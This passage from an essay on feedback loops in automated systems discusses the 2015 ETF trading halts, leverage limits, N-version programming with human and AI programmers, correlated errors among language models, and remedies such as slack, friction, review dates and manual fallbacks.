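One safeguard seems to have set off another during the August 24 market slide. Because of the New York Stock Exchange's precautions, nearly half of the shares that ETFs held did not start trading on time, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Traders cannot easily tell whether a fund is cheap if they don't know what the shares it holds are worth. ETF prices fell rapidly, and 1,278 halts followed. The price bands at NYSE Arca, an exchange for ETFs, then limited how fast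 prices could recover after a halt and may have caused further halts, as Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says* reported. In *US Equity Market Structure* (2015), BlackRock, which sells ETFs, counted 773 halts when prices were rising and 505 when they were falling.

According to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), the gap between the best buying and selling prices that morning grew to about six times its usual size for two ETFs that tracked the S&P 500. A third ETF tracking the same index halted twice, and between the halts its gap reached more than 250 times the average. The halts may have driven buyers away, or a lack of buyers may have caused the halts. The analysis was exploratory and did not try to separate these explanations.

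Neither episode shows that pauses are useless. A pause should be hard to anticipate, do little harm while it lasts and cover all the markets that depend on one another. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* offers some theoretical support for changing the trigger, since the magnet effect in its model is weaker when a halt depends on volatility instead of the price level. European regulators have moved in a similar direction. *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (The TRADE, 2025) describes draft rules from April 2025 that would require exchanges to consider how volatile each kind of asset is and how easily it trades.

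### Adding slack

Slack can be a stock of spare parts, a partition that keeps a failure from spreading, or a staged rollout like the one CrowdStrike adopted after its faulty update. Its financial cost is easy to see because it consists of things that nobody is using.

A buffer tends either to absorb a shock completely or to make little difference. If the first hospital had ordered 3,000 extra boxes instead of 1,000, the wholesaler's 2,000 spare boxes would have run out at once. The unfilled 1,000 would have started the same loop, and the total by morning would have been 227,000. Buffers therefore suit systems whose shocks are frequent and small. Managers also tend to cut a buffer that has worked for years, because it looks like waste.

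Partitions fail when the parts still share a dependency. Amazon's virtual machines and its database were separate services, but the virtual machine service needed the database to renew its leases. Partitions can also cut useful links. If the wholesaler reserves stock for each group of ten hospitals, a rush of orders from one group doesn't affect the other thirty hospitals. But one group may run out of gloves while another has plenty.

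A staged rollout works only if the fault shows up before the next stage begins. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's software was on customers' computers for five months without causing harm before an update exposed it, so a stage of a few days in February would not have revealed it.

### Lowering the gain

Limits on borrowing show how strongly a rule can act on a loop. Suppose a fund has capital C and always holds L times as much in shares. If prices fall by a fraction f, its shares are worth LC(1 − f) and its capital has shrunk to C(1 − Lf). To get back to L times its capital, it must sell the difference between LC(1 − f) and LC(1 − Lf), which is

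L(L − 1) × C × f

If a fund with $100 million of capital keeps its holdings at 8 times its capital, a 1% fall makes it sell $56 million of shares. At 7 times, it sells $42 million. If many such funds together had a gain of 1.2, the lower ratio would reduce it to 0.9, provided that nothing else changed. Each round of selling would then be smaller than the last, so cutting the funds' holdings by an eighth would stop the runaway. It would also reduce their profits in good years by about an eighth, before borrowing costs, which is why they resist such limits.

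The timing of a limit matters as much as its level. If a regulator lowers the limit while prices are falling, every fund has to sell at once, and the rule becomes part of the feedback loop. Some existing rules tighten automatically in this way. CME, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, requires traders to leave a deposit against losses. Its software bases the deposit on the most that a trader's positions could lose in a set of scenarios, usually sixteen. When prices become more volatile, the deposit rises, and a trader without spare cash has to sell, which makes prices more volatile still. Like a stop-loss order, the deposit protects one institution and can destabilise the market. Lo presents the system as a promising example of regulation that adapts to conditions, but concedes that it protects the exchange and does not manage risk to finance as a whole.

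Computer services lower their gain by load shedding, or refusing some work so that they can finish the rest. This harms the customers whose requests are refused. Load shedding fails if those customers' programs retry immediately, so each refusal has to include an instruction to wait.

A feedback loop's gain is hard to target because people rarely know its value. Researchers with complete records of E-mini trading have argued for over a decade about whether that market's gain is near 1. A limit can lower an unmeasured gain, but nobody can then tell whether the gain is low enough.

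### Varying the reactions

Engineers have long tried to make systems safer through variety. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works well only if the teams make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two universities. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. All had passed 200 tests before Knight and Leveson gave them a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would be expected to fail on the same test about 126 times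 if their failures were unrelated. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated. A common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them. When the points form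 a long, flat triangle, the first circle is much larger.

Majority voting among three programs still helped. The average program failed 387 tests, while the average group of three failed 131. The worst program failed 10,469 tests and the worst group only 419. Voting overrode the errors of an occasional terrible program, but it could not correct a mistake that two members of the group shared. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method. I agree if a company can't tell in advance which of its programs is the bad one, though all the results come from one small problem with a clear right answer.

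Models that rate applicants alike can also reject the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulates up to 20 employers, each using a randomly picked language model to choose the best quarter of the applicants for the same job. With 20 employers, about a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of that gap reflects correct rejections, because every employer should reject somebody who cannot do the job.

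It is hard to tell how much of the agreement is excessive. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), that depends on what one expects of independent models and on which models and questions one includes. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, they agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, so 76% agreement looks excessive. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each has a 60% chance on the others, two unrelated models agree exactly 76% of the time. Knight and Leveson's test has the same limitation, since they assumed that every input was equally hard. For someone relying on the vote, though, it doesn't matter whether the programs failed together because they were alike or because the question was hard.

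Interventions should therefore measure diversity among models and deliberately promote it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends checking how models behave, against failures that matter, instead of counting companies or model families. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that equally accurate models with different errors often exist, but that standard training tends not to find them unless developers deliberately look for them.

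Even real variety among models may not help. Voting corrects wrong answers, but the hospitals' agents were all making a defensible decision, and three models from three companies might well all advise stocking up. To lower the gain, some agents have to react less or do the opposite, such as putting off an order when the wholesaler is busy.

### Reducing complexity

Removing hidden interactions makes some failures impossible and shortens the time people need to understand the rest. Sometimes this takes little work. If Knight Capital had deleted its unused code in 2003, the server that missed the 2012 update would have had no old code to run.

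In older systems it is harder to know where to start. Lo and his colleagues analysed American law by treating each section as a piece of software and each reference to another section as a connection. They defined the core as the largest group of sections in which one can get from any section to any other by following references. A change anywhere in the core may affect everything else in it. The core of the banking laws was very large, and Lo recommends reorganising and simplifying those sections before adding more "complicated patches" whose effects nobody knows. A company could map its automated systems in the same way.

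Simplification costs money now and brings a benefit that nobody sees. It can go too far, since a link that spreads trouble may also bring help, as the link between futures and shares did in 2010.

### Limits on AI agents

Several 2026 proposals for AI systems also aim to reduce uniformity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concerns companies that use generative models to write software, defend it and attack it as a test. If all three models have learned the same things, the attacker may overlook the same flaws as the builder, and the system ends up relying on its own verdicts. The paper's full title includes both "measurable independence" and "bounded autonomy". Independence reduces uniformity, and bounded autonomy, which requires an agent to stop at set limits and ask permission, adds slack.

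*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports the worry about self-checking. It found that models grading other models' answers gave weaker models too much credit, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company.

Other proposals target speed. The European rules on trading halts would apply whether a person or an AI system placed the orders. Danielsson and Uthemann want the authorities to have automated facilities for responding to a crisis, which would make intervention faster.

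Loop gain deserves more attention than it gets in these proposals, because a crude limit on it is easy to build. Each message between agents could carry a count of how many times agents had passed it on, and an agent could refuse to continue once the count reached ten. Email systems use such a count to stop messages from looping. The two agents that talked to each other for nine days in Shapira and colleagues' experiment would have stopped after ten messages. The rule would occasionally cut off a long but useful exchange, and a person would have to restart it.

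### Who can claim friction as a remedy?

Both critics and defenders of the speed explanation can favour friction, meaning a deliberate obstacle such as a delay or a request for approval. Critics can accept a fixed delay because it is slack. In the formula T = n × (p + s), it raises s, the time that people can hold up each step. Defenders can reply that the remedy is still to make machines wait. People can also impose a delay without diagnosing the problem. A hospital manager can tell the agent to check less often without knowing that it and thirty-nine others are reacting to one another.

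One good answer from critics is that slowing everything equally leaves the gain unchanged. The gain would fall only if the agents slowed down while the wholesaler restocked as fast as before.

They also answer that every safeguard adds a part that can interact with the rest. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied Chinese shares that also had their own daily price limits. On one measure, the pull towards a share's limit became six times as strong when the market came within 3% of its circuit breaker. The study covered only a small group of shares, but its result fits what happened to ETFs in 2015.

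Where friction is added matters more than how much is added. When Facebook went public on Nasdaq in May 2012, demand was so heavy that the software needed up to five milliseconds to calculate the opening price, more than 100 times longer than usual. Investors could change their orders during the calculation. Each batch of changes made the software start again, and more changes arrived while it did. Staff had to break the loop by hand, and trading began half an hour late, according to Lo. If Nasdaq had refused changes for those few milliseconds, the loop could not have formed, and no investor would have noticed the wait.

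### What slow failures need

None of these measures would have done much to stop Robodebt, where the government had plenty of time but did not act on the warnings. Stopping a slow failure requires something that forces people to look at it and lets them act on what they find.

A review date helps most if the system stops unless somebody renews it. The people who want to continue then have to show that the system is safe, whereas engineers at Morton Thiokol had to show that a launch was unsafe. Reviews can turn into a formality, especially if the reviewers use only records that the system produced. The police chief in Ensign and colleagues' model would approve the patrol software every year unless the review also looked at residents' reports.

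Thresholds should apply to running totals as well as to sudden changes. A shop owner who investigates only when more than £50 goes missing in a day will never catch an assistant who takes £40 a day. If the owner also investigates when the running total passes £300, the thefts will trigger an investigation on the eighth day. The owner should choose both figures beforehand, because an owner already used to losing £40 a day will be tempted to call it normal. A threshold on totals will also raise false alarms, since small honest mistakes add up too.

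Appeals give a system information it lacks, provided that successful ones change the rule as well as the individual decision. If a tribunal overturns the same kind of decision ten times, further decisions of that kind should be suspended. But appeals reveal only the errors people know about and have the energy to fight, so a small number of appeals doesn't prove that a system works. Someone should also check a random sample of cases in which nobody complained.

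Finally, firms need a way to switch back to manual work. A firm that hands its payroll to a program could have its clerks pay one department by hand every few months. This duplicates work and will seem foolish as long as the program runs well. But without this practice, if the firm discovers a fault in the tenth year, it may be unable to turn the program off because its clerks no longer know how to run payroll by hand.

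### Questions to ask about an automated loop

The questions below cover how a failure would grow before turning to speed. Anyone who cannot answer the early ones should skip to the sixth, because a delay or an automatic stop can protect people from a feedback loop they do not yet understand.

1. If the trigger disappeared, would the failure carry on? If not, it is probably a repeated mistake or a one-way chain, and a cap on repetition or a staged rollout may be enough.
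2. How large is each round compared with the one before, on a bad day as well as a normal one? If the answer is near 1 or above it, lower the gain first.
3. Do the forces that restore balance act as fast as those that disturb it? If not, speed up the restoring side or put a delay on the other.
4. Who else would react to the same signal in the same way, and what do they all share? Variety helps only if it makes the average reaction smaller or the strain on the shared thing lighter.
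5. How big a shock can the spare capacity absorb, and has anyone cut it since they last checked?
6. How many rounds would pass before the right person noticed, understood the problem and stopped it? If the harm would be irreversible by then, slow the loop or let a machine stop it.
7. Would people see the safeguard coming, and what would they do to get ahead of it? Test it together with the other safeguards it might set off.
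8. If the harm built up over years, who would have to look, on what date, at what evidence from outside the system, and could they still do the work without it?
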